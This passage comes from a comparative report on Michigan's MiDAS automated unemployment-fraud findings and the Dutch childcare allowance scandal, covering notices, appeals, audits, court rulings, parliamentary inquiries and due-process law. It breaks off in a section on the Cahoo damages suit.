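| May 2015 | Professors Steve Gray and Luke Shaefer | Report a surge in fraud findings to the U.S. Department of Labor |
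| June 2015 | Department of Labor | Says it is reviewing the complaints and will visit |
| August 2015 | UIA | Switches off auto-adjudication |
| January 2016 | The state | Discloses the shutdown in a court filing |
| February and April 2016 | Auditor General | Publishes two critical audits |
| April 2016 | Congressman Sander Levin | Writes to the governor about the fraud findings |
| December 2016 | UIA | Admits that most of the automated findings it has reviewed were wrong |

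The UIA was a party to every appeal, so it heard the judges' warnings directly. In June 2014, Judge Marten Garn threw out the fraud finding against Gregory Saltzman, whom the agency had paid by mistake, and wrote that the agency's evidence "would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter". A UIA examiner had told Garn that he could not find the agency's decision on the fraud question.

CSG's reports were easier to misread because they mostly praised MiDAS for its efficiency and described the missing documents as a challenge for staff, which a manager could have taken for a workload problem. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer who later sued the state for claimants, argued that the UIA should have stopped the automated findings in April 2014. A few rulings were not enough to establish how often MiDAS was wrong, but they gave the UIA enough reason to check a sample of files for errors.

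### Notices that people did not see

Claimants had 30 days to appeal a fraud finding, but many learned of it only after the deadline. The UIA posted notices to the online accounts of claimants who had chosen electronic correspondence, often long after they had stopped drawing benefits and no longer had a reason to log in. *“Robo-Fraud” Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases* (Gerdes, 2016), a paper for bankruptcy lawyers, argued that an agency that really wanted to inform people would not rely on accounts they were probably not checking. The UIA mailed notices to other claimants at the last address it had, and did not follow up when the post office returned them.

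In August 2015, Gray told Michigan Public that many people had received demands for money but had never received the determinations behind them. Others found out when the state took their wages or tax refunds.

By then the deadline had usually passed. Claimants could still appeal late if they had a good reason, but the notices left this out. If a claimant didn't appeal, the finding became final. According to Kohl, the UIA treats it as final even if the claimant never received it.

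Help for claimants was also scarce. Michigan provided free advocates in benefit disputes, but claimants lost access to them after a fraud finding, as Metro Times reported. Gray's law clinic at the University of Michigan had so many requests by August 2015 that it had stopped taking new clients.

To a UIA manager, a claimant who had never seen the notice looked the same as one who accepted the finding.

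The five plaintiffs in Patti Jo Cahoo's lawsuit describe how late the news could arrive. The table gives their accounts and the reasons to doubt them, as the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan set them out in December 2020.

| Claimant | Fraud findings | How the claimant reports learning of them | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cahoo | May 2015 | Bankruptcy, September 2016 | She already knew she might owe a penalty |
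| Mendyk | November 2013 and January 2014 | Attempt to file a new claim, 2017 | She listed debts to the UIA in her 2016 bankruptcy |
| Cole | October 2014 and February 2015 | Statement of debt in the mail, summer 2016 | According to the court, she received an email to check her account |
| Davison | October 2014 and January 2015 | Seizure of her 2015 federal tax refund, date unknown | She could not remember when she had moved |
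| Pak | December 2014 | Seizure of his federal tax refund, 2016 | Someone opened his account the day the notices arrived |

The agency's failure is clearest in Michelle Davison's case. In October 2014 it mailed a questionnaire and then a fraud determination to an address in Flint where, she testified, she no longer lived. The post office returned the determination in November. On 29 December she phoned to unlock her online account and gave the UIA her new address, but the agency did not resend the questionnaire. In January it issued a second determination to the new address, which she says she never received. Judge Lawson called her memory of the move "quite foggy". She appealed late and won in May 2017.

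The UIA sent Kristen Mendyk's notices to a house in Saint Charles that she had left. She accepted that she was supposed to keep her address current, but several later letters came back to the agency, and it did nothing to check whether she knew about the findings. She said she learned about them only in 2017, which is hard to accept in full because she had already listed debts to the agency in the bankruptcy case she began in December 2016. She may have known about the debt without knowing that it rested on a fraud finding. The agency had also begun taking her wages and tax refunds in May 2014, which could have alerted her. The court's opinion says these seizures ended in July 2016 in one passage and July 2014 in another, so they lasted either about two years or about two months.

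Cahoo had neglected the notices in her online account. Before going bankrupt, she estimated that she might owe $12,000, including a penalty equal to the overpayment. Her lawyer suggested that she might need bankruptcy protection, and when she checked her credit report, she found that the debt was almost three times her estimate.

Hyon Pak conceded that the UIA had emailed him, as he had requested. Someone, possibly his wife, opened his account that day and again four days later. Lawson acknowledged that this might weaken Pak's claim, but let all five plaintiffs continue. Pak appealed late in 2017, and the UIA eventually reversed its findings against him.

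By their own accounts, at least four of the five claimants who sued learned of the fraud findings after the UIA had switched off auto-adjudication. Even if some of them had overlooked an earlier notice, they did not appeal then, so the agency learned nothing from them. Whether the agency or the claimant was at fault matters for damages, but much less for how soon anyone could have detected the problem. People who sue over poor notice are not typical claimants, so these five cases cannot show how common it was to learn of a finding this late.

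### Appeals that corrected one case at a time

Claimants who did appeal faced a backlog that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to Auditor General figures reported by FOX 17. Martin, the claimant who had averaged her fortnightly pay, needed a year and a half to clear her name, and Northern Express reported that she did not learn the details of the allegation until the end. An appeal filed in November 2013 that took as long would have ended in May 2015, three months before the shutdown.

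The UIA often dropped the accusation at the hearing. Gray said that agency staff would often concede they had no evidence of fraud. Sometimes nobody from the agency came, as in June 2015, when a judge cleared the IT specialist known as Sue. Deb Fragel, an advocate who travelled to hearings with claimants, complained to FOX 17 that she would arrive to learn the case was over. Once the agency had given up, the judge had little reason to examine how MiDAS had reached its finding, and the outcome did not help other people with the same error in their files.

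The agency could also attribute its losses on appeal to new evidence. In a 2017 announcement, the State of Michigan noted that claimants often present facts at a hearing that the agency did not have before. That explanation is reasonable for appeals in general, but Robert Kester and Nathan Gazza had already sent the UIA the information that later cleared them.

Complaints outside the hearing system also led to individual corrections. The UIA fined a Plainwell man named Griffey over a job at the restaurant chain Panda Express, where he had never worked. He sent proof from the company, but the fine remained. After FOX 17 (2015) contacted the agency, an employee cleared the fine within a couple of weeks. Griffey said staff told him that they were still getting used to the system and that it had "glitches".

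The UIA later used one such correction as a legal defence. Grant Bauserman, the lead plaintiff in a state lawsuit filed in September 2015 over seized tax refunds, had appealed, and the agency had reconsidered his case and returned his money. Its lawyers then argued that the system had worked as it should and that he had nothing left to sue over, according to the Detroit Free Press' *Ruling awaited on class-action suit against UI Agency* (2016). By that reasoning, the agency could repay each person who challenged it without ever having to answer for its treatment of everyone else.

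Judges had little power over the system as a whole. In February 2016, Judge Stephen Goldstein threw out the allegations against Daniel Di Gregorio, a crane operator who had received a demand for $33,000, because the UIA had not specified what he had done wrong. According to Gerdes, an appeals commission later reversed the decision, ruling that Goldstein had exceeded his authority. Even a win did not always stop the demands. Di Gregorio's wife said the agency sent him a new demand for $6,000 weeks after Goldstein's decision. Blanche Jackson of Detroit told Michigan Public that she had received a bill for $4,000 after winning her appeal.

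UIA managers also complained repeatedly to a senior official of the hearing system, who then pressured judges who criticised MiDAS too strongly, according to the Detroit Free Press' *Judges feel pressured after blasting Michigan jobless agency* (2017). One judge protested that he was on an agency "hit list" and could no longer hear fraud cases. An agency lawyer asked for "appropriate action" against a judge who had attacked the system. Such complaints threatened one of the few sources of written evidence about what was going wrong.

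### The penalty fund

False findings brought in money. The UIA's contingent fund, mostly fines from fraud cases, grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million in 2016, according to The Guardian's *Michigan unemployment agency made 20,000 false fraud accusations* (2016). One year after MiDAS started, the fund had passed $69 million, according to Kohl. David Blanchard, a lawyer for claimants, accused the state of "balancing the books on the backs of Michigan's poorest and jobless". Gray worried that the agency was also multiplying its determinations to obtain more federal money.

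The growth of the fund does not prove that officials kept MiDAS running for the revenue. The starting balance was probably low because the agency had gone more than three years without collecting fraud penalties. The increase also covers about two years before the launch, and some of the money came from people who had lied. After its full review in 2017, the UIA was to refund $20.8 million, about 13 percent of the fund. The comparison is rough because refunds could include benefits as well as penalties, but it suggests most of the balance came from other cases.

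Blanchard's accusation also fits a later event better than the delay. In December 2016, 16 months after the UIA stopped making automated findings, legislators voted to use $10 million from the fund to balance the state budget. Showing that revenue motivated the delay would take more direct evidence, such as a record of officials weighing the revenue against errors they knew about.

The fund shows that the UIA had little financial reason to look for its mistakes. A false finding could bring in a penalty of four times the overpayment, while the claimant had to find the time and money to contest it. If each false finding had cost the UIA money from the start, its managers would probably have investigated sooner.

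### How outsiders exposed the pattern

Individual appeals could not show how sharply fraud findings had risen, but the yearly totals did. Shaefer, a professor of social work at the University of Michigan, counted 27,000 fraud cases in public data for 2014. This was five times the number in a typical year and twice the previous record, according to FOX 17's *Unemployment fraud investigation* (2015). The increase alone did not prove that the findings were false, since better software might have caught more fraud, but Gray had found that most of the clients he met were innocent. In May 2015 the two professors sent their report to the Department of Labor, which oversees the state's scheme.

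The Sugar Law Center, a Detroit legal advocacy group, had sued in April with the United Auto Workers union and seven claimants. Its lead lawyer, Tony Paris, told Michigan Public (2015) that the determinations did not show where the underlying discrepancy came from. After the lawsuit became public, many more people called the centre, and by July it had a list of about 250 people with questionable fraud allegations. That was less than 1 percent of the number of findings from 2014 alone, so even the advocates closest to the problem saw little of it.

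The governor's office and the UIA told FOX 17 (2015) that they could not comment because of the ongoing lawsuit. The attorney general's office asked for another 60 days to respond in court.

Reporters kept finding cases that a basic check should have caught. In July 2015, FOX 17's *Despite never collecting a penny, state unemployment fining people thousands of dollars* described people the agency had fined for fraud although they had never received benefits. The penalty was usually a multiple of the overpayment, so their fines should have been zero.

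The Department of Labor was following the coverage, and one of its specialists had emailed a FOX 17 article to the UIA's director. An official wrote that the article raised the question of whether the agency was handling misrepresentation cases correctly, but also that "the additional visibility is not helpful". The UIA insisted the system was working properly. In late June, a department spokesman said federal staff would make an on-site visit.

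On 7 August the UIA switched off auto-adjudication. That month it withdrew about 8,500 fraud cases from the hearing system for review, according to The Guardian's *Inside Michigan's faulty unemployment system that hit thousands with fraud* (2016). A spokesperson later said that only 8 percent of the cases it had checked held up. The 4,955 cases that claimants settled through appeals may not include the withdrawn ones. If so, claimants contested up to a fifth of all fraud findings, rather than the 7 percent calculated from settled appeals alone.

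Press coverage may have been decisive. Kohl quotes the company that built MiDAS as saying that the state came to it only once the problem was a big enough issue in the papers, and suggested that "maybe you should turn it off now". The company had an interest in presenting the matter as the state's responsibility. The lawsuit, the federal review and the state auditors' work overlapped with the coverage, so their effects cannot be separated. The written federal rule that staff must make fraud determinations came too late to have prompted the state to stop the system. It appears in a letter to all states dated 1 October, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal Requirements to Protect Individual Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention* (2015).

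The UIA did little to publicise the change. In the autumn it said employees would start double-checking MiDAS's findings. The state disclosed in a January 2016 court filing that it had stopped using the system to decide fraud cases, and argued that this made the federal lawsuit moot.

### The two audits and the public admission

The Michigan Auditor General lists its MiDAS audit as released on 5 February 2016, and the audit contains appeals figures up to the summer of 2015. Judge Lawson's December 2020 opinion is therefore almost certainly wrong to date the report to June 2015, which would mean that the UIA had the results before the shutdown. The agency would still have known before publication that auditors were examining the system.

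In that first audit, the auditors examined MiDAS's security and access controls and how it handled appeals. They tracked the backlog from June 2013, before the launch, and found that judges had upheld only 8 percent of fraud determinations. They recommended better processing controls for appeals. The UIA generally agreed and said it had already changed how MiDAS worked with the hearing system's software.

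The second audit, listed as "Claimant Services" in Michigan Auditor General's *Archive 2016* (2016), followed in April. Its project number ends in 14, so the auditors had probably opened it in 2014. They found that the UIA based fraud findings on innocuous answers such as "I needed the money", did not give people enough detail to defend themselves, and kept writing to addresses after letters had come back as undeliverable. FOX 17 reported that the auditors also wanted the agency to gather more information before finding fraud. The UIA agreed with the findings and said it had made changes.

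The agency agreed that its procedures were poor, but this did not lead it to reopen old cases. Levin, a Democrat from the Detroit suburbs, wrote to Governor Rick Snyder on 25 April and called for a review of every fraud finding since the system's launch. The state answered that its law did not allow it to reopen cases more than a year old. By then, that limit would have excluded all findings from roughly the first 19 of the 22 months of auto-adjudication, so the agency's delay in noticing its errors would have reduced the number it had to correct.

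In WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases*, UIA spokesman Ken Silfven blamed employers for supplying inaccurate information and insisted that "there's nothing wrong with the system". Federal officials rejected the one-year limit because Michigan had not been complying with federal law when it made the findings. The state risked losing $100 million in federal funding if it refused to reexamine the cases.

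In December 2016, the UIA released the results of its first review, the source of the 93 percent error rate. It had repaid $5.4 million to 2,571 people by then. Snyder told the *Detroit Free Press* that "the system didn't work well" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2017). Levin welcomed the results and asked the state to review the other 30,000 findings from the same period.

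## Why did Dutch objections, courts and parliament take years longer?

Michigan judges threw out most of the fraud findings they reviewed, but few claimants' cases reached a judge. Dutch parents could appeal a clawback to the country's highest administrative court and still lose, because from 2011 until October 2019 that court agreed with the Benefits office that the law required full repayment. Warnings from the office's legal adviser and the National Ombudsman changed little. Only in June 2019, after reporters had asked for the evidence, did the Ministry of Finance accept that the office had wrongly treated the CAF 11 parents as potential fraudsters. This was almost five years after the office stopped their allowances.

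### Objections and complaints

Parents who disagreed with a decision first had to file an objection with the Benefits office itself. If the office rejected it, they could appeal to a district court and then to the Council of State, so a slow answer to the objection delayed any appeal.

Some CAF 11 parents waited more than two years. They also had little basis for arguing their case, because the office had not told them which documents were missing or wrong. The office did not handle objections independently either. State secretary Menno Snel told the Dutch House of Representatives committee that when staff asked for help with a case heading for court, the question went back to the anti-fraud team.

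On the tax side of the same administration, officials could consult specialists outside the normal chain of command about difficult cases. The Benefits office had no such structure. It had tried to create one but gave up within six months.

Objections could also make a harsh policy look sound. In early 2016, Snel's predecessor, Eric Wiebes, had doubts about the full clawbacks from customers of De Parel, a childcare agency suspected of fraud. Officials had prepared figures for him showing that 87 percent of the parents still had no right to an allowance after the office assessed their objections. He left a meeting with the De Parel team convinced that the parents were malicious. But the figure was poor evidence that the clawbacks were fair, because the office was still applying the all-or-nothing rule and the 87 percent could include parents with only a small gap in their payments.

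Complaints were no faster. González Pérez, the lawyer for the CAF 11 parents, complained to the National Ombudsman, who referred her to the tax administration's complaints department. She made no progress there and returned to the Ombudsman in March 2016, but he sent her back again. He began his investigation that November, more than two years after the office had stopped the allowances.

### What judges did not see

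Parents who reached a court could not be sure the judge had the whole file. In May 2019, officials acknowledged in an internal memorandum that the office had not produced all the documents in court proceedings over CAF 16, another group investigation. The committee concluded that officials had sometimes supplied information, including in court files, "for the purpose of achieving a particular legal or political outcome", but did not say how often. The omissions mattered because a judge with only one parent's papers could see that a receipt was missing, but not that the office had stopped hundreds of allowances at once.

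Many appeals ended without a ruling. Appellants withdrew 21.2 percent of appeals before the hearing and another 5.1 percent at the hearing or later, according to the district courts' review of their part in the affair. These figures shocked Schuurmans (2021), a professor of administrative law at Leiden. Some appellants may have withdrawn because the office conceded, so the figures do not show how many gave up.

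### The Council of State's reasoning until 2019

The Council of State (Raad van State) decides benefit disputes through its Administrative Jurisdiction Division. The court developed its strict line in a series of rulings from 2011 and explained it most fully on 8 June 2016. The reasoning had three steps:

1. Parents had a right to the allowance only if they could show that they had paid the full cost of childcare. If they could not, the office had to set the allowance at zero.
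2. Section 26 of the General Act on Means-Tested Benefits made the parent liable for the entire resulting debt, and no provision allowed the office to waive or reduce it.
3. Section 3:4 of the General Administrative Law Act forbids decisions that harm people out of proportion to their purpose. But an authority has to weigh those interests only where other laws leave room for it, and the court held that the benefit laws left none.

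Professor Zijlstra concluded in his paper for the committee that, because of the third step, the judges never tested whether a clawback was proportionate.

| Date of ruling | The parent's problem or argument | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2011 | Childcare agreement did not state the price, hours or duration | No allowance |
| 21 August 2013 | Clawback caused serious financial hardship | Hardship made no difference |
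| 10 December 2014 | Clawback violated the European right to property | An advance payment was not the parent's property |
| 8 June 2016 | Parent wanted a share of the allowance for the costs they had paid | No share |
| 8 March 2017 | Office had unlawfully stopped a CAF 11 parent's allowance during the year | Office had to assess the months before the stop separately |
| 2018 | Parent had not paid €190 of €17,062 | No allowance |
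| 24 April 2019 | Parent had not paid €115.44 of €11,891 | Gap too small to justify setting the allowance at zero |
| 23 October 2019 | Parents had paid only part of the costs | Office could award a proportionate allowance |

The parent who lost in 2018 had failed to pay 1.1 percent of the costs, and the one who won in April 2019 had failed to pay 1.0 percent. The court noted that the second parent had paid every month, but that parent probably won mainly because the court had begun to rule less strictly.

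The Benefits office had chosen the strict reading of the law itself, but by 2016 it was telling judges that the law gave it no choice. It also opposed a tolerance threshold, such as accepting proof of 95 percent of the costs, arguing that any percentage would be arbitrary and that parents might take advantage of it. Yet in September 2014 its management team had decided that it could award proportionate allowances in some cases. The committee could not establish what happened to that policy.

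González Pérez defended the court, despite having good reason to resent the system. She argued that the court's rulings had allowed for humane treatment since 2013 and that the office had ignored this. Zijlstra disagreed, and the 2016 and 2018 rulings support him, although the court made a few narrow exceptions.

The judges also heard little criticism from their own profession. Zijlstra found no discussion of the all-or-nothing rulings in Dutch legal journals before 2018, seven years after the rulings began.

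### The change of course

On 23 October 2019, the court abandoned the rule in two cases. Under the Childcare Act, the allowance depends on the family's means and the cost of childcare. The judges now interpreted this to allow the office to award part of the allowance to a parent who had paid part of the costs. They also decided that section 26 made the parent liable for the debt but did not require the office to collect all of it. The office could therefore weigh the parent's interests, and the proportionality test applied both to setting the allowance and to reclaiming it.

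The relevant laws had not changed. The court attributed its reversal to the severe financial consequences it had seen in many cases and to reports by the National Ombudsman and a government research council. In one of the two cases, the office had demanded €34,566 from a family.

The office had defended the rule as a deterrent, arguing that if parents could lose only the part they could not prove, some would overstate their costs and hope to avoid a check. The court accepted that prevention mattered but did not think it justified taking away the whole allowance.

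Professor Marseille, who testified to the committee, welcomed the result but not the explanation. He found the strict reading of section 26 understandable, but thought the Childcare Act had always allowed a proportionate allowance. In his view, the court should have admitted that its earlier interpretation was wrong. He also believed the judges would have accepted a milder policy from the office at any time. Zijlstra considered that possible but unlikely. The office never tried a milder policy, so nobody can know which of them was right.

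### The judges on their own part

Van Ettekoven (2021), the president of the Administrative Jurisdiction Division, replied to the parliamentary committee in a law journal in January 2021. He called it decidedly unusual for a committee of MPs to pass legal judgment on the highest administrative court. But he also accepted much of the criticism, according to *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023), a study of parliamentary and judicial control in the affair. He acknowledged that the judges had cared too much about consistent case law and too little about people's circumstances. He said the lower courts had offered little resistance, but his court should have done more with the attempts they did make, such as one in Rotterdam in 2013.

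The court then examined its own record, with guidance from an outside committee led by the rector of Utrecht University. The resulting report, Raad van State's *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* ("Lessons from the childcare allowance cases"), was published in November 2021. The court regretted that it had abandoned the strict line too late, according to the legal news site Advocatie's article *Raad van State biedt excuses aan voor te strenge lijn in toeslagenaffaire*. It also accepted that parents had not received the protection they could expect from the highest administrative court.

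The district courts were equally critical of themselves. According to Bolhuis's summary of the two reviews in *Mens of computer* (2021), most judges saw little room for leniency even when they thought the outcome disproportionate. A small minority, mainly in Rotterdam and The Hague, departed from the strict line. Bouwmeester writes that the Council of State consistently overruled such judgments, so lower-court judges who followed its case law at least spared parents a win that would probably have been reversed on appeal.

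Six days after the court published its review, two MPs argued that the Council's double role, advising the government and judging disputes between citizens and the government, can make it appear partial (Van Nispen and Omtzigt, 2021, *Motie van de leden Van Nispen en Omtzigt*). In this affair, however, the Council's advisers had been more protective of recipients than its judges. They had recommended a hardship clause in 2004 and warned in 2013 that a new anti-fraud bill would weaken recipients' access to justice.

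### A phone call that nobody made

Ministers had a chance to end the rule almost five years before the court did. In November 2014, officials told Wiebes that full clawbacks could put parents in serious financial difficulty. He wondered in a margin note why the office reclaimed everything and not just the unpaid contribution. The tax administration proposed changing the law, and he agreed to phone Lodewijk Asscher, the social affairs minister, if Asscher's officials wanted to keep the existing rules.

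In January 2015 they decided not to propose a change. Nobody told Wiebes, so he never made the call. Asscher testified that his officials had never shown him the proposal.

This failure occurred even though both ministers knew that some parents faced very large clawbacks. Responsibility was divided between them, with one in charge of paying the allowance and the other in charge of the rules. Asscher was also working on a new system in which the government would pay childcare providers directly. He later conceded that this would have done nothing for parents already in debt. The government dropped the plan in 2018.

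### The Palmen memo

In November 2016, shortly after the Ombudsman announced his investigation, the Benefits office's managers asked Sandra Palmen to examine CAF 11. As the office's new technical coordinator, she advised on the law. She noticed that the parents' lawyer kept asking the same questions and that colleagues had not always answered them correctly or fully.

Palmen sent her memo on 13 March 2017, five days after the Council of State ruled in favour of a CAF 11 parent. She concluded that the office had acted reprehensibly. It had stopped about 300 people's benefits for an invalid reason, asked for the same documents repeatedly and ignored objections for two years. She advised the office to uphold the lawyer's complaint and compensate the parents, possibly through settlements.

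The managers discussed the memo the next day, but Palmen's superior, Gerard Blankestijn, said they did not discuss its substance. They should have filed it with the minutes but did not. The office invited González Pérez to talks that spring, but asked her for more evidence about each parent. Palmen, who attended, told the committee that this contradicted her advice. Blankestijn did not mention the memo when he briefed Wiebes or Snel about CAF 11. He testified that it had been "simply a recommendation" and that the office was doing what the Ombudsman wanted anyway.

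Officials referred to the memo in a briefing paper for Snel on 5 June 2019, but the reference was gone from the next version two days later. The committee could not find out who was responsible. Parliament received the memo in October 2020 without its most important passages, and got the full text that December, after a committee member had read the legal advice aloud at a hearing.

If Palmen's advice had been followed, the CAF 11 parents would probably have received compensation more than two years earlier. It would not have ended the all-or-nothing rule, because her criticism was about how the office had stopped payments and handled objections.

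### The Ombudsman's report

The National Ombudsman published his report on CAF 11 on 9 August 2017. He found that the tax administration had treated the parents unfairly, taken far too long over their objections and left them in an impossible position for years. He recommended that it follow the legal procedure in future, state exactly which documents were missing, reconsider the rejected objections, apologise to the parents and compensate them.

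Wiebes wrote on a draft response that "we should not be too humble". In September, the MP Pieter Omtzigt asked whether the sudden stop and the clawbacks had caused parents unnecessary harm. Wiebes, who had learned of the Ombudsman's report just over five weeks earlier, answered that there was no evidence that they had. He called this answer idiotic under oath in 2020.

Snel took over in October and followed his officials' advice to apologise only to parents who turned out to be entitled to the allowance. Others could file individual claims for damages. The Benefits office therefore had to decide who deserved an apology under the same rules that had led to the clawbacks.

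Officials also assured both men that the office had stopped cutting off whole groups in 2016. Wiebes, Snel and the head of the tax administration, Jaap Uijlenbroek, therefore treated CAF 11 as an isolated case that was already being put right. None of them asked how many other groups the office had treated this way before 2016. The question was easier to overlook because the Ombudsman's report covered a single agency, but it was still obvious, as Snel later admitted.

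### The lawyer, the reporters and the MPs

After receiving another request for documents in May 2017, González Pérez broke off the talks and took the case to Omtzigt, who spent the next two years questioning the government. In a parliamentary debate in March 2019, Snel promised to have auditors examine the other CAF cases.

On 28 May 2019, reporters from the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws asked the Ministry of Finance when it had first received signs of fraud at Dadim, the childminding agency in CAF 11. To answer, officials drew up a chronology, which they could have done at any time in the previous five years. They discovered that the ministry had given parliament the wrong date for the health service's warnings, and that the office had been careless in stopping the allowances. A week later, Uijlenbroek concluded that the parents had been right.

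Even then, Snel did not stop collecting from everyone. In August, officials told him that the other CAF cases involved 8,405 known parents, of whom 4,527 had tax or benefit debts. They advised against suspending collection for all of them, partly because people might take it as an admission that those cases had gone wrong too. Snel agreed to postpone only irreversible steps, such as garnishment. He suspended collection in all benefit cases on 4 November, after Omtzigt, Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party and a third MP submitted a motion.

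Leijten's party had given Snel a collection of parents' accounts that August, including some from people with the intent or gross negligence label. Parliament then pressed for details, and by the end of October Snel was reading how officials applied the label. In 2020, a random check found that 94 percent of the labels were unjustified by the standards of that time. This is the closest Dutch figure to Michigan's 93 percent, but the two are not equivalent. The check also counted labels as unjustified when officials had not properly recorded a reason or told the parent the grounds, so it does not show that 94 percent of the parents were blameless.

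Throughout 2019, the government withheld internal documents from parliament. Prime Minister Mark Rutte argued that officials and ministers must be able to exchange views freely before they reach a decision. That concern is reasonable, but the committee found that the government regularly applied the exception for officials' personal views too broadly. Without Palmen's memo, for example, MPs lacked legal advice they needed to judge what the office had known.

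### What the two inquiries concluded

The 2020 committee blamed all three branches of the state. Parliament and the cabinet had made a law with too little room for individual circumstances, the tax administration had treated parents as a group rather than as individuals, and the judges had neglected their duty to protect them. Ministers had received many warnings but treated each as a separate incident, and they passed little information on to their successors. Several ministers complained that the tax administration kept politically important information from them. The committee accepted that this had hampered them, but faulted them for not asking more questions.

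The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, four weeks after the committee reported. Snel had already left office, and Asscher and Wiebes no longer held the posts they had when the clawbacks peaked.

The first committee was not asked to judge parliament's own conduct, and its members included Leijten, one of the main campaigners. The second inquiry, by the House of Representatives, did examine parliament. It concluded in 2024 that MPs had passed poor laws, failed to repair them and, along with journalists, pushed for a tougher fraud policy. It was also harsher on the judges, finding that they had known how devastating the policy was and ignored it. It recommended moving the Administrative Jurisdiction Division out of the Council of State and into the ordinary judiciary, and warned that the same patterns could still produce new scandals.

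A few MPs and reporters eventually exposed the affair, but parliament as a whole had missed several chances. In 2010 it passed a motion asking the government to recover money from fraudulent childminding agencies and spare parents who had acted in good faith, but the government continued to bill the parents. In 2014 MPs rejected an independent investigation into parents' debts, and in 2016 they voted down a proposal to reclaim only the unpaid contributions from De Parel's customers.

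### Late review or a shared premise?

Bouwmeester examines parliament's control over a law before it takes effect and scrutiny by parliament and the courts afterwards, and finds serious failures at both stages. The study is less reliable on technology, because Bouwmeester attributes the government advisory committee's finding of institutional bias to an algorithm, when that finding concerned the group investigations. The mistake does not affect the analysis of parliament and the courts.

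Early scrutiny of a bill can achieve little when politicians agree on what they want, as the 2013 anti-fraud bill shows. The Council of State warned that parliament was moving too fast to examine the bill properly. But most MPs wanted even stricter rules, and both chambers passed it unanimously within six months of their debate on the Bulgarian fraud.

Much the same was true of the all-or-nothing rule. The highest court was ruling on its main elements by 2011, two years after the Benefits office adopted it, and kept upholding it for another eight years. With faster hearings, most parents would only have lost sooner. They needed a judge, minister or parliamentary majority willing to question whether a family should lose the whole year's allowance over a small gap in its paperwork.

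Delay did more damage in the group investigations. The Council of State never accepted that the office could stop a CAF 11 parent's allowance mid-year without following the legal procedure, but it did not rule on this until March 2017, about two and a half years after the stop. An earlier ruling could have restored payments while parents still had a childcare place. According to González Pérez, the office did not carry out the judgment until December 2019, when the government began compensating the whole group.

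## What did the law require before a sanction, and what does it require now?

The US Constitution and a general Dutch law on government decisions already required authorities, normally, to hear people before taking away their benefits. Neither stopped the wrongful sanctions. Michigan's courts spent years deciding whom claimants could sue, by what deadline and for what. The Dutch law has an exception for financial decisions that an authority can later undo. Michigan now requires a person to examine the evidence of intent before the UIA can penalise anyone for fraud. The main Dutch reform limits how much a family can lose over a small error.

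### Due process in the United States

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states from taking a person's property "without due process of law". Property includes wages, tax refunds and benefits to which the person is legally entitled. The state must tell the person what it intends to do and why, and give them a chance to respond. Two Supreme Court rulings from the 1970s largely determine how much of this must happen before the state acts.

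The first, *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), concerned how New York City ended welfare payments. A caseworker first discussed the problem with the recipient. The city then sent a letter giving its reasons at least seven days before payments stopped, and the recipient could reply in writing to a more senior official. Recipients could get a hearing in person only after the payments had stopped. The court ruled that this was too late, because someone who depended on welfare might have nothing to live on while waiting. It required the city to let recipients appear in person, present evidence and question the witnesses against them before it stopped payments. An impartial official then had to decide the case and give reasons.

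Even the procedure the court rejected gave people more protection than MiDAS did. New York's recipients spoke to a caseworker and learned the city's reasons in advance, but the UIA's questionnaire did not tell claimants what they had supposedly misreported.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court allowed an agency to do less. George Eldridge received disability benefits from the federal Social Security Administration. Officials asked him about his condition, obtained medical reports, and sent him a letter explaining why they thought his disability had ended. He replied in writing, and they stopped the benefits. The court decided that he was not entitled to a hearing in person first. It weighed three factors:

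- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure would lead to a mistake, and how far additional safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

Eldridge's interest was weaker than that of a welfare recipient because disability benefits did not depend on financial need. The risk of error was also lower, since the decision rested mainly on medical reports that he could inspect and answer in writing. If he won later, the government would pay him the missing benefits.

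In the MiDAS cases, the same factors favor more protection before a sanction. Many of the accused had recently been out of work, and a fraud finding could leave them owing five times the overpayment. The decision depended on what a person had intended, which wage records could not show. Having an examiner read the claimant's explanation would have taken staff time, but the UIA later reversed about 85 percent of the findings it attributed to the computer program. *Mathews* probably did not require an in-person hearing for every claimant. A letter setting out the facts, a real chance to reply and an examiner's decision might have been enough.

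### Zynda: changing the system without repaying the money

In April 2015, a union, a legal centre and seven claimants filed *Zynda v. Arwood*, asking a federal court to change the system and order the state to return the money it had taken. Besides their due process claim, they argued that the fourfold penalty was an excessive fine and that the questionnaire pressured people to incriminate themselves. They also objected that the UIA presumed that claimants, not employers, had given the false information.

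In *Zynda v. Arwood*, the state asked Judge Robert Cleland of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan to dismiss the case, but did not challenge the due process claim at that stage. In 2016, Cleland let the claimants seek an order requiring constitutional procedures in future. He could not order the state to return garnished wages or intercepted tax refunds, because the Eleventh Amendment generally prevents federal courts from making a state pay for past wrongs. He could restore a person's current eligibility for benefits, but not reopen an old case to pay benefits the state had withheld.

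On 11 January 2017, Cleland ordered the state to suspend collection from people with fraud findings dated between 1 October 2013 and 7 August 2015. The state agreed to the order, according to the press report *Judge halts collections against Mich. jobless claimants in fraud foulup*. The state could resume a collection only after reviewing it individually and notifying the person.

The order did not immediately stop every deduction. Bridge Michigan followed the case of Jason Doss, a Ford worker who had been losing a quarter of his pay to the UIA for nearly two years. The UIA took $212.57 on 17 January and $196.36 on 3 February, the day after the parties settled. These deductions did not necessarily violate the order, since the UIA may have reviewed his case first.

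The January order suspended collection, and the UIA announced on 6 January that it would review the remaining old cases. Both steps came before the settlement that is often credited with them. The settlement made these and other changes binding. The UIA agreed to send fraud determinations by post as well as email, to obtain wage records showing which week the pay was for, and to delay collection while an appeal was pending. According to the UIA's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), trained staff had reviewed all potential fraud cases since August 2015.

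### Cahoo: the claim as alleged

Patti Jo Cahoo and her fellow plaintiffs sued individual officials and contractors for damages. The officials claimed qualified immunity. This US doctrine protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was already so clearly established that a reasonable official would have known it.

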